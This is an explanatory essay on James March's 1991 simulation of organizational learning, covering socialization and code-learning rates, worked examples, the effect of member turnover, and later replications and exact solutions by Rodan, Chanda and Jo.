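# Member turnover and organizational learning in March's exploration–exploitation model, and what it implies for the growth of the AI safety field

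## March's model of how an organization and its members learn from each other

Organizations teach their members accepted beliefs and revise those beliefs based on what some members know. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated this two-way learning in a small computer model of an organization with fifty members. An organization whose members adopt its beliefs quickly can end up with less knowledge than one whose members learn slowly, and replacing some of the quick learners with ignorant newcomers can increase its knowledge. The paper had over 20,000 citations by early 2018, according to *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* (2018) by Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey. Whether its lesson applies to a young and growing field such as AI safety research depends on the details of the model, which are few enough to cover in full.

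James March (1928–2018) trained as a political scientist and worked from 1953 to 1964 at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where he wrote *Organizations* (1958) with Herbert Simon and *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) with Richard Cyert. The book with Cyert challenged the assumption that firms have perfect knowledge and exist to maximize profit. According to Stanford GSB's obituary, *James G. March, Professor of Business, Education, and Humanities, Dies at 90* (2018), these early works opened a new field of study. Between leaving Carnegie and joining Stanford in 1970, March was the founding dean of social sciences at the University of California, Irvine. The school hired about 45 academics, mostly very young, chiefly because they were interesting. Kavanagh (2013), in *Making, Breaking and Following Rules*, regards Irvine as a real-life forerunner of March's simulation, which also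 begins by bringing together people with assorted opinions, fifty in its case. The parallel is suggestive, but no data from Irvine went into the model.

March studied how organizations divide their time and money between exploration and exploitation. Exploration means searching for new possibilities by experimenting, taking risks, and playing with ideas. Exploitation means using and refining what is already known. An organization needs both, but they compete for the same resources. An organization that only explores runs many experiments and never gets good at anything, while one that only exploits can settle into a tolerable practice and never discover a better one.

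March argued that experience is a biased guide to the right balance between exploration and exploitation because feedback favors exploitation. The benefits of exploitation (such as product development) come sooner, more certainly, and often closer to the people who did the work than the benefits of exploration (such as basic research). Each success at a familiar activity also makes the organization more competent at it, which makes further success more likely and unfamiliar alternatives less attractive. An organization can become so good at an inferior method that trying a superior one never seems worthwhile. March wrote that such adaptive processes become "effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run".

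The simulation isolates one place where this happens, the teaching of new and old members. (The paper also contains another model, about competition between organizations, which is a separate matter.)

### The parts of the model

In March's model, reality is a list of 30 points, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each point is like a yes-or-no question that matters to the organization, such as whether a certain method works. In the first case March considered, membership is fixed and reality never changes.

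The organization has 50 members. On each point, a member believes +1, believes −1, or has no opinion (0). Starting beliefs are random, with the three values in equal proportions, so the average member begins right on 10 points, wrong on 10, and with no opinion on 10.

The organizational code, or simply the code, is the set of shared beliefs, norms and procedures that an organization teaches its members. It is found in rules, forms, manuals and customs. March represents it in the model as another list of 30 values, all starting at 0. When he writes that the code "learns", he means only that a rule changes these values.

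Nobody in the model observes reality. Members do not run experiments or notice that a belief has turned out to be wrong. They also do not talk to one another, and influence each other only through the code. The program compares beliefs with reality to measure knowledge and to identify the superior group. Code knowledge is the share of the 30 points on which the code is right, and individual knowledge is the same share averaged over the members. The superior group consists of the members whose beliefs match reality on more points than the code's do, and information about reality enters the organization only through the selection of this group.

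Learning in the model depends on two rates. The socialization rate, p1, is the chance per period that a member replaces a belief that differs from the code's with the code's belief. The code learning rate, p2, sets how readily the code adopts the majority view of the superior group.

### One period, step by step

1. The program counts how many points each member has right and how many the code has right. Members who beat the code form the superior group. A tie does not qualify.
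2. For each point, the program finds the majority view within the superior group. If the code already agrees with it, the code stays as it is. If the code disagrees, it stays unchanged with probability (1 − p2)^k and otherwise switches to the majority view. Here k is the net majority against the code: the superior members who differ from the code on that point, minus those who do not.
3. For each point on which the code has an opinion, every member who differs from it switches to the code's view with probability p1. Where the code is blank, it influences nobody.

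The exponent in step 2 works as if each of the k net dissenters had a separate chance p2 of changing the code, so the code stays the same only if all of them fail. At p2 = 0.5, a net majority of one changes the code half the time and a net majority of five changes it 97 percent of the time. Even a "slow" code with p2 = 0.1 changes 65 percent of the time when the net majority is ten. The speed at which the code learns therefore depends on how many superior members there are and how far they agree, as well as on p2. March noted that it probably depends on the size of the organization for the same reason.

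Some details come from people who rebuilt the program. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, had March's original program to work from and calculates k by adding up the +1s and −1s in the superior group, so members with no opinion don't affect it. Chanda and colleagues also ignore blank beliefs when they count the majority. They specify that steps 2 and 3 both use the state at the end of the previous period, so members learn from the old code while the code learns from the members' old beliefs. This timing matters for the example below.

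The published description of March's model does not perfectly match the program that produced his numbers. *Replicating agent-based models Revisiting March's exploration–exploitation study* (Chanda and Miller, 2019) examined the disparities. Chanda and colleagues built their version from the text alone and later found that March's program contained extra steps, to which they attribute only minor differences in the values for fixed membership.

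### A worked example

Take a reality of four points and an organization of three members, A, B and D.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Points right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | + | − | + | + | |
| Code | + | + | 0 | − | 1 |
| A | + | − | + | 0 | 3 |
| B | − | − | + | − | 2 |
| D | + | + | − | − | 1 |

A and B have more points right than the code, so they form the superior group. D only ties with it and stays out.

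When p2 = 0.5, the code is likely to correct its error on point 2. A and B both hold the correct belief there, so k = 2, and the code keeps its error with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and corrects it with probability 0.75. On point 3, the code has no belief and A and B are both right, so the code has a 0.75 chance of adopting the correct belief. On point 1, A and B hold opposite beliefs, so the code keeps its correct one. On point 4, A has no opinion and B shares the code's mistake, so the code does not correct it.

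Meanwhile, A and B are learning from the old code, which is wrong on point 2. Each drops the correct belief with probability p1, so both drop it in the same period with probability p1 × p1. This is 0.81 if p1 = 0.9 and 0.01 if p1 = 0.1.

The code can improve only by learning from members who disagree with it, but those members are continually adopting the code's beliefs. Every later result in the model depends on which of these two processes is faster. If the code adopts the correct belief in time, A and B may still lose it this period, but they will relearn it from the code. If the code fails to change and both members convert, then A, B, D and the code all hold the same false belief about point 2, and the organization cannot recover the correct one unless someone new arrives. The probability of this outcome is 0.25 × 0.81, about one in five, under fast socialization and 0.25 × 0.01, or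 one in four hundred, under slow socialization.

Socialization also helps here, because B starts out wrong on point 1, where the code is right, and a high p1 corrects that belief sooner. On point 4, the correct answer is +, but no member believes it, so no combination of learning rates could bring it into the code. An organization with fixed membership can learn only what some member believed at the start.

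### How the code comes to know anything

The group learns about reality even though none of its members can see it. Chanda and colleagues traced the opening periods of the full model, with 30 points, 50 members and p2 = 0.5, and their figures show fairly clearly how this happens.

The code starts blank, so it has nothing right. Practically every member has at least one point right and so counts as superior to the code. The code therefore first adopts the majority opinion of the whole membership. Because members' opinions are random, this makes the code right on about 40 percent of points and wrong on about 40 percent. Members learn nothing from the code while it is blank.

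As the code improves, members need more points right for it to learn from them. A code with 12 points right learns only from members with 13 or more, which with random starting beliefs is about eight of the fifty. Those eight have on average about 14 points right and 8 wrong, so on any given point each is a good deal more likely to be right than wrong, and their majority vote is more reliable still. In one more period the code goes from 40 to 60 percent right. Later gains are slower because the threshold keeps rising while socialization reduces the differences the code could learn from.

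Rodan considers it one of the paper's most important and least noticed insights that people in a suitable organization can learn where each of them alone could not. Kavanagh is less impressed and points out that the model has this ability by design. The code selects experts by their overall scores, without information about which of their beliefs are true, so it copies their mistakes along with their knowledge. Kavanagh has a point, because selecting the superior group gives the system information about reality that it did not have to learn, and a real organization may not be able to identify such people. But given that selection, majority voting among people who are somewhat better than the rest is enough to produce the collective learning.

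### What happens when membership is fixed

March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting of the learning rates, with nobody joining or leaving. In every case, beliefs converged until the code and all fifty members agreed on every point, though their shared beliefs were not necessarily correct. Beliefs have to converge because each adjustment removes a difference between the code and a member, and nothing creates new differences. The consensus is stable because once nobody knows more than the code, the superior group is empty.

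Fast learning brings consensus sooner, but the organization knows more at consensus when its members are socialized slowly. Knowledge was highest by far when members adopted the code slowly (low p1) and the code learned quickly from them (high p2). Each member has good reason to adopt the code, which is more accurate than the average person, but, as March put it, "the code can learn only from individuals who deviate from it".

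Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced this to a formula. Shrink reality to a single point, let the code be wrong about it, and let exactly one member be right. Write p for the socialization rate and q for the chance per period that the code copies the right answer. Each period has three possible outcomes. The code learns, with probability q, and the truth has won. Or the code fails to learn and the member converts, with probability (1 − q)p, and the truth has lost. Or neither happens, and the next period is a fresh start on the same terms. The chance that the truth wins in the end is then

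q / (p + q − pq).

Some values show how much turns on p:

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| q = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Jo's version also shows when fast socialization hurts. If the code is wrong, a high p destroys the belief that could have corrected it, whereas if the code is already right, a high p only spreads the right answer faster and everyone ends up in the same place as under a low p. On balance, then, slower socialization leads to a better final state. But it also keeps members ignorant for longer, which matters if the organization has to act before the process is finished.

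In Jo's formula, a faster-learning code always increases what the organization ends up knowing. In March's simulation, it does so when members learn slowly but has the opposite effect when they learn fast. March reported this without explaining it. A likely reason is that March's code, unlike Jo's, can pick up errors. A code that learns quickly fills in many points early, some of them wrongly, and fast-learning members adopt them at once. A slower code leaves more points blank for a while, and members don't change their beliefs on those points to match the code.

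The advantage of slow socialization also depends on what members believe at the start. Chanda and colleagues overwrote 15 percent of each member's initial beliefs with errors, which left members about 28 percent right and 43 percent wrong. Majority voting magnified the errors, so the code's first draft was 7 percent right and 84 percent wrong. With a code that inaccurate, even badly mistaken members could join the superior group. An organization of mostly fast learners then reached about 35 percent code knowledge, and one of mostly slow learners about 17 percent. The paper's explanation is that slow learners spend longer exposed to a terrible code and lose more of what they knew. Fast learners start to have the advantage when errors replace roughly 10 percent of the initial beliefs, which is not very far from March's own starting point. The case for slow socialization therefore assumes that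 members' errors are random and scattered, and it fails when their beliefs lean the wrong way.

The benefit of slow socialization also depends on the code learning only from the superior group. When Chanda and colleagues let the code learn from all members alike, the speed of socialization did not affect what the organization eventually knew. In this model, varied beliefs are worth preserving only because the code learns from the members whose beliefs are more accurate.

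### Fast and slow learners together

March also simulated organizations that mixed fast learners (socialization rate p1 = 0.9) with slow learners (p1 = 0.1). At every average rate he tried, the mixed organization ended up with more knowledge than one whose members all learned at that average rate. Chanda and colleagues confirmed this with 10,000 runs per setting. Their mixed organizations reached over 80 percent code knowledge when seven-eighths of the members were slow learners, and about 70 percent when seven-eighths were fast.

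A mix of fast and slow learners can do better than a uniform group with the same average learning rate because it is less likely to lose a correct belief all at once. Suppose two members hold a correct belief that the code lacks. If both learn at a rate of 0.5, the probability that both give it up in the same period is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The fast learner is almost certain to give up the belief, but the slow one will probably keep it for several more periods, and one holder is enough to preserve it. In Jo's general form, the two rates are p + δ and p − δ, and the chance of losing both holders at once is 1 − δ²/p² times what it would be if both rates were p. In Jo's one-point model with q = 0.5, the correct belief eventually wins 91 percent of the time with the mixed pair and 76 percent with the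 uniform pair.

Fast and slow learners do not share the benefit equally. March measured what members knew after 20 periods, before the consensus was complete. The gains in knowledge came disproportionately from the slow learners, because the code could learn from their lingering disagreement. The fast learners received most of those gains because they adopted each improvement in the code almost as soon as it appeared. Slow learners get no comparable benefit from having fast learners around, and they know less than the fast learners for much of the time. They do eventually catch up. In the runs by Chanda and colleagues, the average knowledge of the two groups came within one percentage point of each other after 55 periods when most members were slow learners, and after 43 when most were fast.

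An organization needs some members who are slow to adopt its code, but no individual has an obvious reason to be one of them. March thought that if people choose how readily to conform, there will probably be too few slow learners for the organization's good. Turnover offers a way around this problem because newcomers, whom the organization has not yet had time to teach, disagree with the code without having to resist it.

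## What happens in the simulation when members are replaced

After the runs with fixed membership, March let each member leave with probability p3, the turnover rate, in every period. A newcomer immediately replaces anyone who leaves, so the organization always has fifty members. Newcomers start with random beliefs, as the original members did. At p3 = 0.1, about five members leave per period and the average stay is ten periods. After twenty periods, only about six of the original fifty remain.

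The best-informed members are as likely to leave as the worst-informed, and their replacements are right on only about 10 of the 30 points. One might therefore expect every replacement to reduce the organization's knowledge.

### Turnover under slow and fast socialization

March tried a range of turnover rates at two socialization rates, slow (p1 = 0.1) and fast (p1 = 0.9). He set the code learning rate p2 at 0.5, ran the simulation 80 times per setting, and recorded code knowledge after 20 periods.

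When socialization was slow, code knowledge fell as turnover rose. When socialization was fast, moderate turnover increased code knowledge, and only higher rates reduced it. The directions of these effects are safer to rely on than the exact values in the printed curves, because March's description of the model differs from his program in ways that Chanda and Miller examined.

Jo found the same two patterns in a one-point organization with a single member, who starts out right while the code is wrong. With a socialization rate of 0.7 and a code that copies the right answer with probability 0.6, the member has a 51 percent chance of being right after two periods if nobody is replaced. As turnover rises, that chance increases to at most 52 percent and then falls. With a socialization rate of 0.4, the chance is 60 percent without turnover and falls as turnover rises. The first gain is tiny,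 and Jo's figures describe the member's belief while March's describe the code, so this is weak support for the size of March's effect, but it shows that the reversal can occur in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Turnover helps when the code learns too slowly to adopt the member's correct belief before socialization removes it. Jo also found that if the code learns fast enough, having no turnover is best at every socialization rate over those two periods.

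### Why ignorant newcomers can improve the code

Turnover does not change p1, so newcomers adopt the code's beliefs at the same rate as founders did. But because newcomers keep arriving, there are always some members who have had little time to adopt those beliefs and still differ from the code.

Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but March writes that the gains from turnover "come from their diversity." Most of what a long-serving member knows is already in the code, so the organization loses little when that member leaves. A newcomer's beliefs are mostly worse than the code's, but they do not repeat it, and occasionally one of them is right where the code is wrong.

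In the four-point example from the fixed-membership model, reality is + − + +. Suppose that A, B, D and the code have all settled on + + + −, which is right on points 1 and 3. Nobody now holds the correct belief about point 2. Then a newcomer, E, who believes + − 0 −, replaces D. E is right about point 2 but has only two points right in total, the same as the code, so E can't yet influence it. Now suppose that E adopts the code's correct belief on point 3 before giving up the correct belief on point 2. E then has three points right, more than the code, and is the only member of the superior group. With p2 = 0.5, the code has an even chance of correcting point 2 in the next period.

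E had to learn something from the code before the code could learn from E. The same is true in the full model, and a calculation that is not in March's paper shows how large the effect is. Suppose the code is right on 24 of the 30 points and wrong on 6. A completely untaught newcomer has about a one in forty million chance of being right on 25 or more. After one period of fast socialization, the newcomer has adopted nine-tenths of the code's beliefs that differed from their own, and the chance that the few remaining differences leave them right on more points than the code is about 4 percent. With five arrivals per period, such a newcomer appears in roughly one period out of five, usually with a single belief that is right where the code is wrong.

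Under slow socialization, a newcomer takes about 22 periods to reach the same 4 percent chance. The average stay when p3 = 0.1 is ten periods, and by then the chance is still below half a percent. Only one newcomer in ten stays for 22 periods, so most leave while they still know too little for the code to learn from them. March attributed the poor results of slow learning with rapid turnover to inadequate exploitation, and this is probably a large part of what he meant.

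March also gave a real-life example of useful ignorance. The chemist Michael Polanyi believed he would never have conceived one of his theories had he known more about current developments in physics. Powerful objections that turned out to be false would have put him off. Polanyi's case is closer to that of someone who has learned most of a field's beliefs and missed a few than to that of a random newcomer.

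### How many members remain unsocialized

The number of members whom the code has not yet converted depends on both turnover and socialization, and a short formula (again not March's) gives it. Hold the code fixed and take one point on which it has an opinion. Let U, the unsocialized share, be the chance that a member has not yet converted to the code on that point, counted just after the period's newcomers arrive. There are two ways to be unsocialized:

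- The member has just arrived, which has probability p3.
- The member stayed, was already unsocialized, and did not convert in the latest round, which has probability (1 − p3)(1 − p1)U.

Once the share has settled, it must equal the sum of the two:

U = p3 + (1 − p3)(1 − p1)U

Solving for U gives

U = p3 / (p1 + p3 − p1p3).

This formula has the same form as Jo's formula for whether a lone correct belief survives, because both depend on which of two events happens first, here replacement or conversion. Jo's exact solution for turnover in the one-member organization agrees with it. Once the code is right, the member is right in the long run with probability 1 − U/2, because an unsocialized member in that model guesses between two answers.

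| | p1 = 0.9 | p1 = 0.5 | p1 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3 = 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| p3 = 0.1 | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| p3 = 0.5 | 53% | 67% | 91% |

At a turnover rate of p3 = 0.1, about 11 percent of members are unsocialized in the fast organization and 53 percent in the slow one. The fast organization would have to replace half its members every period to reach 53 percent.

Without turnover, fast socialization leaves only 1 percent of members unconverted on a given point after two periods, and practically none after that. Turnover of 0.1 gives this organization differing beliefs it would otherwise lack. With slow socialization, 12 percent of members are still unconverted after twenty periods even without turnover, about the same share that turnover produces in the fast organization. The slow organization therefore already has varied beliefs when March takes his measurement. Turnover raises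 its unsocialized share to more than half by removing people who had begun to combine the code's knowledge with their own.

On any given point, a third of unsocialized members disagree with the code, a third happen to agree with it, and a third have no opinion. So about two of the fifty members disagree with the code on that point when U = 11 percent, and about nine when U = 53 percent.

The formula's result also depends on when members are counted because, as Jo noted, the order of socialization and turnover matters in the simplified model. If newcomers are counted after a round of socialization, the shares at p3 = 0.1 fall to about 1 percent in the fast organization and 47 percent in the slow one. The two organizations still differ, but the 11 percent figure describes the members at only one moment in the period. Because the real code keeps changing while members learn from it, the formula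 is a guide to how much variety turnover maintains but cannot predict how much the code will learn.

### What the code knows and what its members know

With fixed membership, the code and the members end up holding the same beliefs. Turnover prevents this because newcomers keep arriving with little knowledge. Higher turnover also gives the average member less time to learn. March found that turnover has a strong and consistently negative direct effect on average individual knowledge. A turnover rate that improves the code can therefore leave the average member knowing less.

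The formula for U can be used to estimate the gap. Suppose the code is right on 80 percent of points. Socialized members match it, and unsocialized ones are right a third of the time, so average individual knowledge is (1 − U) × 80 percent plus U × 33 percent. With p3 = 0.1, this is about 75 percent under fast socialization and 55 percent under slow. In the fast organization, newcomers lower the average by 5 percentage points, so turnover raises the average only if it improves the code by more than that. At p3 = 0.01, the loss is about half a point, which a much smaller improvement in the code could offset, so average individual knowledge need not fall at very low rates of turnover.

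The average also hides a difference between longer-serving members and recent arrivals. March reported that when moderate turnover improves the code, longer-serving members know more too, because they have had time to learn the improvements. Recent arrivals bring the average down. Whether turnover improves knowledge therefore depends on which knowledge the organization acts on. Code knowledge is the better measure if decisions follow written procedures, but a good code is of limited use if decisions rest on the judgment of whoever is handling the matter and half the staff have yet to learn it.

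### When reality changes

When reality is fixed, turnover is a remedy for learning too fast, and an organization that socializes its members slowly can do without it. In a changing world, slow socialization only delays the need for turnover. March let each point of reality flip, from + to − or the reverse, with probability p4 per period, and called this turbulence. He set p4 at 0.02, so a given point changes about once in fifty periods and at least one of the 30 points changes in about 45 percent of periods. With both learning rates at 0.5, he followed the code for about a hundred periods, once with no turnover and once with p3 = 0.1.

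Without turnover, code knowledge rose to a moderate level, then declined to chance accuracy and fluctuated randomly around it. With turnover, code knowledge stayed at a moderate level.

In the printed results, a code that guesses on every point scores about 0, even though it is right about half the time. Rodan, who had March's program, scores each correct belief as +1 and each false one as −1 and takes the average. March's figures for the changing world presumably use the same scale. If so, a code that falls to 0 has lost all its advantage over guessing but is still right on about 15 of the 30 points.

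The decline follows from how members and the code learn. Suppose everyone agrees with the code and the truth about one point changes. The code now has one fewer point right, and so does every member. Since all the scores have dropped together, the superior group is still empty, and the organization has no sign of the change. The same happens with each later change. March added that the trouble starts before agreement is complete, because the organization's capacity to change falls below the rate at which the world changes.

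Once beliefs are frozen, an organization with p4 = 0.02 loses on average 4 percent of its remaining advantage over chance each period, so the advantage halves about every 17 periods. An organization that reached consensus with 80 percent of its beliefs right would be right on about 65 percent of points 17 periods later and about 57 percent after another 17, even though its members would still be unanimous.

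A newcomer who happens to hold the correct belief can break this deadlock. If reality has changed on point 7, about a third of newcomers arrive with the belief that is now correct. Any of them who adopts enough of the rest of the code before losing that belief will score above the code, which can then learn from them. A newcomer who has not yet learned from the code has about one chance in 20,000 of outscoring it when it has 20 points right, but about one in 50 when it has fallen to 15. The code can therefore learn from more of its newcomers as it gets worse, which helps to explain why knowledge levels off under turnover instead of drifting all the way down. March's newcomers bring this benefit because the organization does not select them for agreement with the code.

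Other versions of the simulation reproduce at least the first half of this result. In Rodan's runs, which lasted 200 periods in a more slowly changing world, an organization without turnover had learned nothing by the end, and some turnover allowed it to learn. Bray and Prietula (2007), in *Extending March's Exploration and Exploitation*, wrote a new program and ran it for 200 periods with p4 = 0.02, as in March's experiment. They also report that knowledge degenerates without turnover and that a modest turnover rate, p3 = 0.02, prevents this.

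Their next experiment was less encouraging about such a low rate. In an organization with one manager and 132 subordinates, the average member was right on 50 to 51 percent of points without turnover and on 51 to 54 percent with it, and the differences were not statistically significant. Unlike in March's test, the manager, who stands in for the code, learned from a single best-informed subordinate instead of from a majority. The figures are also averages across members, which newcomers lower. Still, they suggest that 2 percent turnover may be too little to keep members well informed when 2 percent of reality changes every period.

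### The conflict over tenure

Turnover benefits members unevenly, as does a mix of fast and slow learners. The code improves by drawing on newcomers' differing beliefs, but newcomers know the least, and some leave before they have learned much from it. Long-serving members contribute little that is new, yet they receive most of the benefit when the code improves.

March saw a conflict of interest in this, especially when reality is changing. The organization then needs turnover to keep its code from decaying, but the rate that is best for the code may not be best for the average member, let alone every member. An individual does best with secure tenure in an organization where other people come and go. March thought members would therefore probably seek tenure for themselves while restricting it for others.

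In the slowly socializing organization with p3 = 0.1, the code is right on 80 percent of points and the average member on 55 percent. A member who was certain to stay would eventually reach 80 percent. Exempting that one member from turnover would reduce the flow of newcomers by only a fiftieth and would barely lower the code's accuracy.

Members in March's simulation leave at random and cannot bargain over who goes, so the prediction about tenure is inferred from who benefits. It is plausible because each exemption from turnover harms the organization so little. But if all fifty members are exempt, no newcomers arrive, and in a changing world the accuracy of the code they all rely on eventually falls to chance.

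## How much turnover is best, and whether the result holds up

March found that moderate turnover helps an organization that socializes its members quickly, but he gave a figure for "moderate" only once, when he set turnover at 10 percent per period for the organization in the changing world. He did not search for the best rate, but Rodan did, using much longer runs, and found that it was about 1 percent per period in a stable world.

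### Turnover over 200 periods

Rodan ran each organization for 200 periods, 80 times per setting, at three socialization rates. Each period, the program removes a fixed proportion of the members at random, rather than giving each member a separate chance of leaving. If that proportion is not a whole number of people, the remainder becomes the chance of one more departure. With fifty members, 1 percent turnover means one replacement every other period on average, or about a hundred over the run.

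In the stable world, organizations without turnover already did well, scoring between 0.7 and 0.82 on Rodan's scale, which runs from −1 to +1 with chance at 0. If no blank beliefs remain, that is 85 to 91 percent of points right. The best turnover rate improved on this by 8 percent on average. Rodan doesn't say whether that means 0.08 on the scale or 8 percent of the baseline, but either way the share of points right rises by three or four percentage points, or about one extra point out of thirty. This gain is small but probably real, because chance should move an average over 80 runs by less than one percentage point if the thirty points vary more or less independently.

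Turnover made a much bigger difference in the changing world, where the average gain was 42 percent. The baseline there was about zero, so this must mean 0.42 on the scale. An organization with the best turnover rate was therefore right on roughly 71 percent of points, against 50 percent without turnover, or about six more points out of thirty. Rodan's world also changes more slowly than March's. Each point has a 1 percent chance per period of being redrawn at random, and half of all redraws leave it as it was, so a given point flips about once in 200 periods instead of once in 50. (Rodan also writes that the world had changed almost completely by period 100. Under this rule only about 63 percent of points would have been redrawn by then, so the program may have changed the world faster than the description implies.)

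Rodan also found that the best turnover rate was about ten times higher when socialization was fast than when it was slow. This may be because the unsocialized share of members, U = p3 / (p1 + p3 − p1p3), is roughly p3/p1 when turnover is low. An organization with p1 = 0.9 therefore needs almost nine times as much turnover as one with p1 = 0.1 to keep the same share unsocialized. If the code learns best at a particular unsocialized share, the best turnover rate has to rise almost in proportion to the socialization rate.

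Turnover also changes whether fast or slow socialization produces more knowledge. Slow socialization produced more, as it does with fixed membership, when turnover was below 0.3 percent per period in the stable world or 0.1 percent in the changing one. Fast socialization produced more when turnover was above 3 percent in the stable world or 10 percent in the changing one. In an organization of fifty, 0.3 percent is one replacement about every seven periods, so slow socialization is better only when membership hardly changes. Once newcomers supply enough variety, socializing them slowly mostly delays their learning.

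Rodan reports that some turnover was better than none in every case, including slow socialization. March had found that with slow socialization, turnover only reduced the code's knowledge. Differences in method, including the time of measurement, can account for this disagreement. March measured after 20 periods, when some slowly socialized members still haven't adopted the code's beliefs. Rodan measured after 200 periods, when practically all of them have, so even an organization with slow socialization needs newcomers.

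March and Rodan also seem to have measured different things: March's turnover curves show the code's knowledge, while Rodan's appear to show the members' average. Rodan reports that in the changing world, knowledge falls back to zero at 100 percent turnover, as one would expect if all fifty members had just arrived with random beliefs. The code's knowledge would stay above zero, because each period it could still learn from the members who happened to have the most accurate beliefs. Newcomers lower the members' average as soon as they arrive, so the best turnover rate for the members' knowledge should be lower than the best rate for the code's.

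The size of the organization and the number of points seem to matter less. Rodan repeated the experiments with 30 and 50 members and with 30 and 50 points, and saw no sign that these choices altered the comparisons.

### Exact results for a single belief

Jo's one-point version of the model shows more clearly how the best turnover rate depends on time. As before, p is the socialization rate, and q is the chance per period that a wrong code copies the right answer from a member who has it.

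Jo adds turnover by letting the member leave with probability u per period. The organization has only one member, and each replacement guesses, so half of them arrive with the right belief. For any u above zero, the chance that the member is right in the long run is

(p + (½ − p)u) / (p + (1 − p)u).

This formula does not depend on the code's learning rate q or on the starting beliefs. The first row below repeats the chance that a lone correct member prevails over a wrong code when there is no turnover and q = 0.5. The other rows come from the long-run formula.

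| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| u = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| u = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| u = 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

With fast socialization, the chance of being right is 0.53 with no turnover and 0.99 with 1 percent turnover. As the turnover rate u gets closer to zero without reaching it, the chance approaches 1.

The jump occurs because Jo's code can move only towards the truth. It copies a member only if the member is right and the code is wrong, so once it is right it stays right. A wrong code becomes right only if a newcomer arrives with the correct belief and the code copies it before the newcomer gives it up. Any single newcomer may fail to correct the code, but if newcomers never stop arriving, one eventually will. After that, turnover only does harm, because half of all newcomers arrive with the wrong belief and have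 to learn the right one, so the best long-run policy is the lowest turnover rate above zero.

Rodan's reversal also appears here, in a purer form. The slow socializer does best without turnover, but any amount of turnover makes the fast one do best in the long run.

But the long run can take hundreds of periods to arrive. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, Jo's rules imply that if both the code and the member are wrong, an organization with 1 percent turnover takes about 380 periods on average to correct the code, and one with 10 percent turnover takes about 39. An organization that cannot wait that long needs more newcomers, even though each one lowers members' knowledge once the code is right.

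Jo also solved the model for the first two periods. Starting again from a correct member and a wrong code, the chance that the member is right after two periods is

(½ − p)(1 − p)u² − (2p² + pq − 7p/2 + 1)u + (1 − p)² + pq.

For p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 this comes to 0.46 + 0.08u − 0.04u², which is highest at u = 1, so the organization does best to replace its member every period. Even then it is right only half the time, because a new member is guessing. Guessing does better only because a member who stays has probably unlearned the truth by then.

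Applying Jo's rules for longer shows how the best rate falls as the deadline recedes. Jo does not print the values for 20 and 200 periods, but they follow from the same starting point and the same p and q:

| Periods | Best turnover rate | Right at that rate | Right without turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 20 | 29% | 76% | 53% |
| 200 | 7% | 95% | 53% |
| No limit | just above 0 | almost 100% | 53% |

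March measured after 20 periods and Rodan after 200, so one would expect Rodan to find a lower best turnover rate even if both had measured the same thing.

The gains in this table are far larger than Rodan's gains of three or four percentage points over 200 periods in a stable world. It is harder for newcomers to help in March's full model, where the code can lose a correct belief and learns from a newcomer only if the newcomer's overall score on the thirty points is higher than the code's. Jo's solution explains why a little turnover can correct a false consensus, but it is a poor guide to how much knowledge a real organization, or even March's simulated one, would gain.

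### The best rate when reality changes

When reality can change, Jo's code no longer stays right forever, and the best turnover rate no longer shrinks to zero. Jo writes v for the chance per period that reality is redrawn at random. As in Rodan's program, half the redraws change nothing, so v is twice March's turbulence rate p4. For p = q = 0.5, the turnover rate that gives the member the best chance of being right in the long run is

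u* = (v² + 3v − √(2v(v + 3)(3v + 1))) / (v² − 3v − 2).

At v = 0.02, the numerator is −0.297 and the denominator is −2.060, so the best turnover rate is about 0.14. At v = 0.1, they are −0.588 and −2.290, and the best rate is about 0.26. March's changing world corresponds to v = 0.04, for which the formula gives 0.19. Rodan's corresponds to v = 0.01, for which it gives 0.11. For small v, the best rate grows roughly in proportion to the square root of v, so when the world changes four times as fast, the best rate is somewhat less than twice as high.

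More turnover does not fully make up for a faster-changing world. At the best turnover rate, the member is right about 75 percent of the time when v = 0.02 and only 61 percent when v = 0.1. The rate doesn't have to be exact, since halving or doubling the best rate of 0.14 at v = 0.02 lowers accuracy by only about three percentage points. But at a rate of 0.01, which works very well in the long run when reality is fixed, the member is right just 57 percent of the time.

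These rates are best for the member, but the code would do better with more turnover. Jo's rules imply that at v = 0.02 the code is right about 85 percent of the time when u = 0.14, and about 96 percent when the organization replaces its member every period. The code then gets a new guess each period and keeps only the correct ones, but no member stays long enough to learn anything. This is an extreme case of the conflict between code knowledge and individual knowledge, and it arises largely because there is only one point to be right about. March's model has thirty points, and a newcomer who hasn't yet learned from the code almost never outscores a good code on them, so replacing everyone would leave the code with hardly anybody to learn from.

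Jo's percentages also don't apply directly to large organizations. In a one-member organization, 14 percent turnover per period brings in one newcomer about every seven periods. In an organization of fifty, 1 percent turnover brings in one about every two periods. If the code needs a certain number of fresh opinions per period, a large organization can get them at a much lower turnover rate than a small one, and the lower rate leaves it with fewer ignorant members. Jo's exact results for turnover cover only the one-member case, although the same method extends to more members.

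### Whether other people can reproduce the result

Chanda and Miller tried to rebuild March's simulation from the published article alone but could not reproduce his graphs. According to Chanda's *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary* (2021), they then obtained the program from March and found three features that the article either leaves out or contradicts. When they removed these features, March's theoretical findings became stronger.

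This is reassuring about the general argument, but it leaves the turnover figures uncertain. Chanda does not name the three features in this account or say which of March's experiments each affected. Chanda and colleagues found only minor differences for fixed membership, and they did not study March's turnover experiments. There is no particular reason to think that the turnover effect came from an undocumented step, but the heights of March's turnover curves, and the turnover rate at which the upper one peaks, are less well supported than his results for fixed membership.

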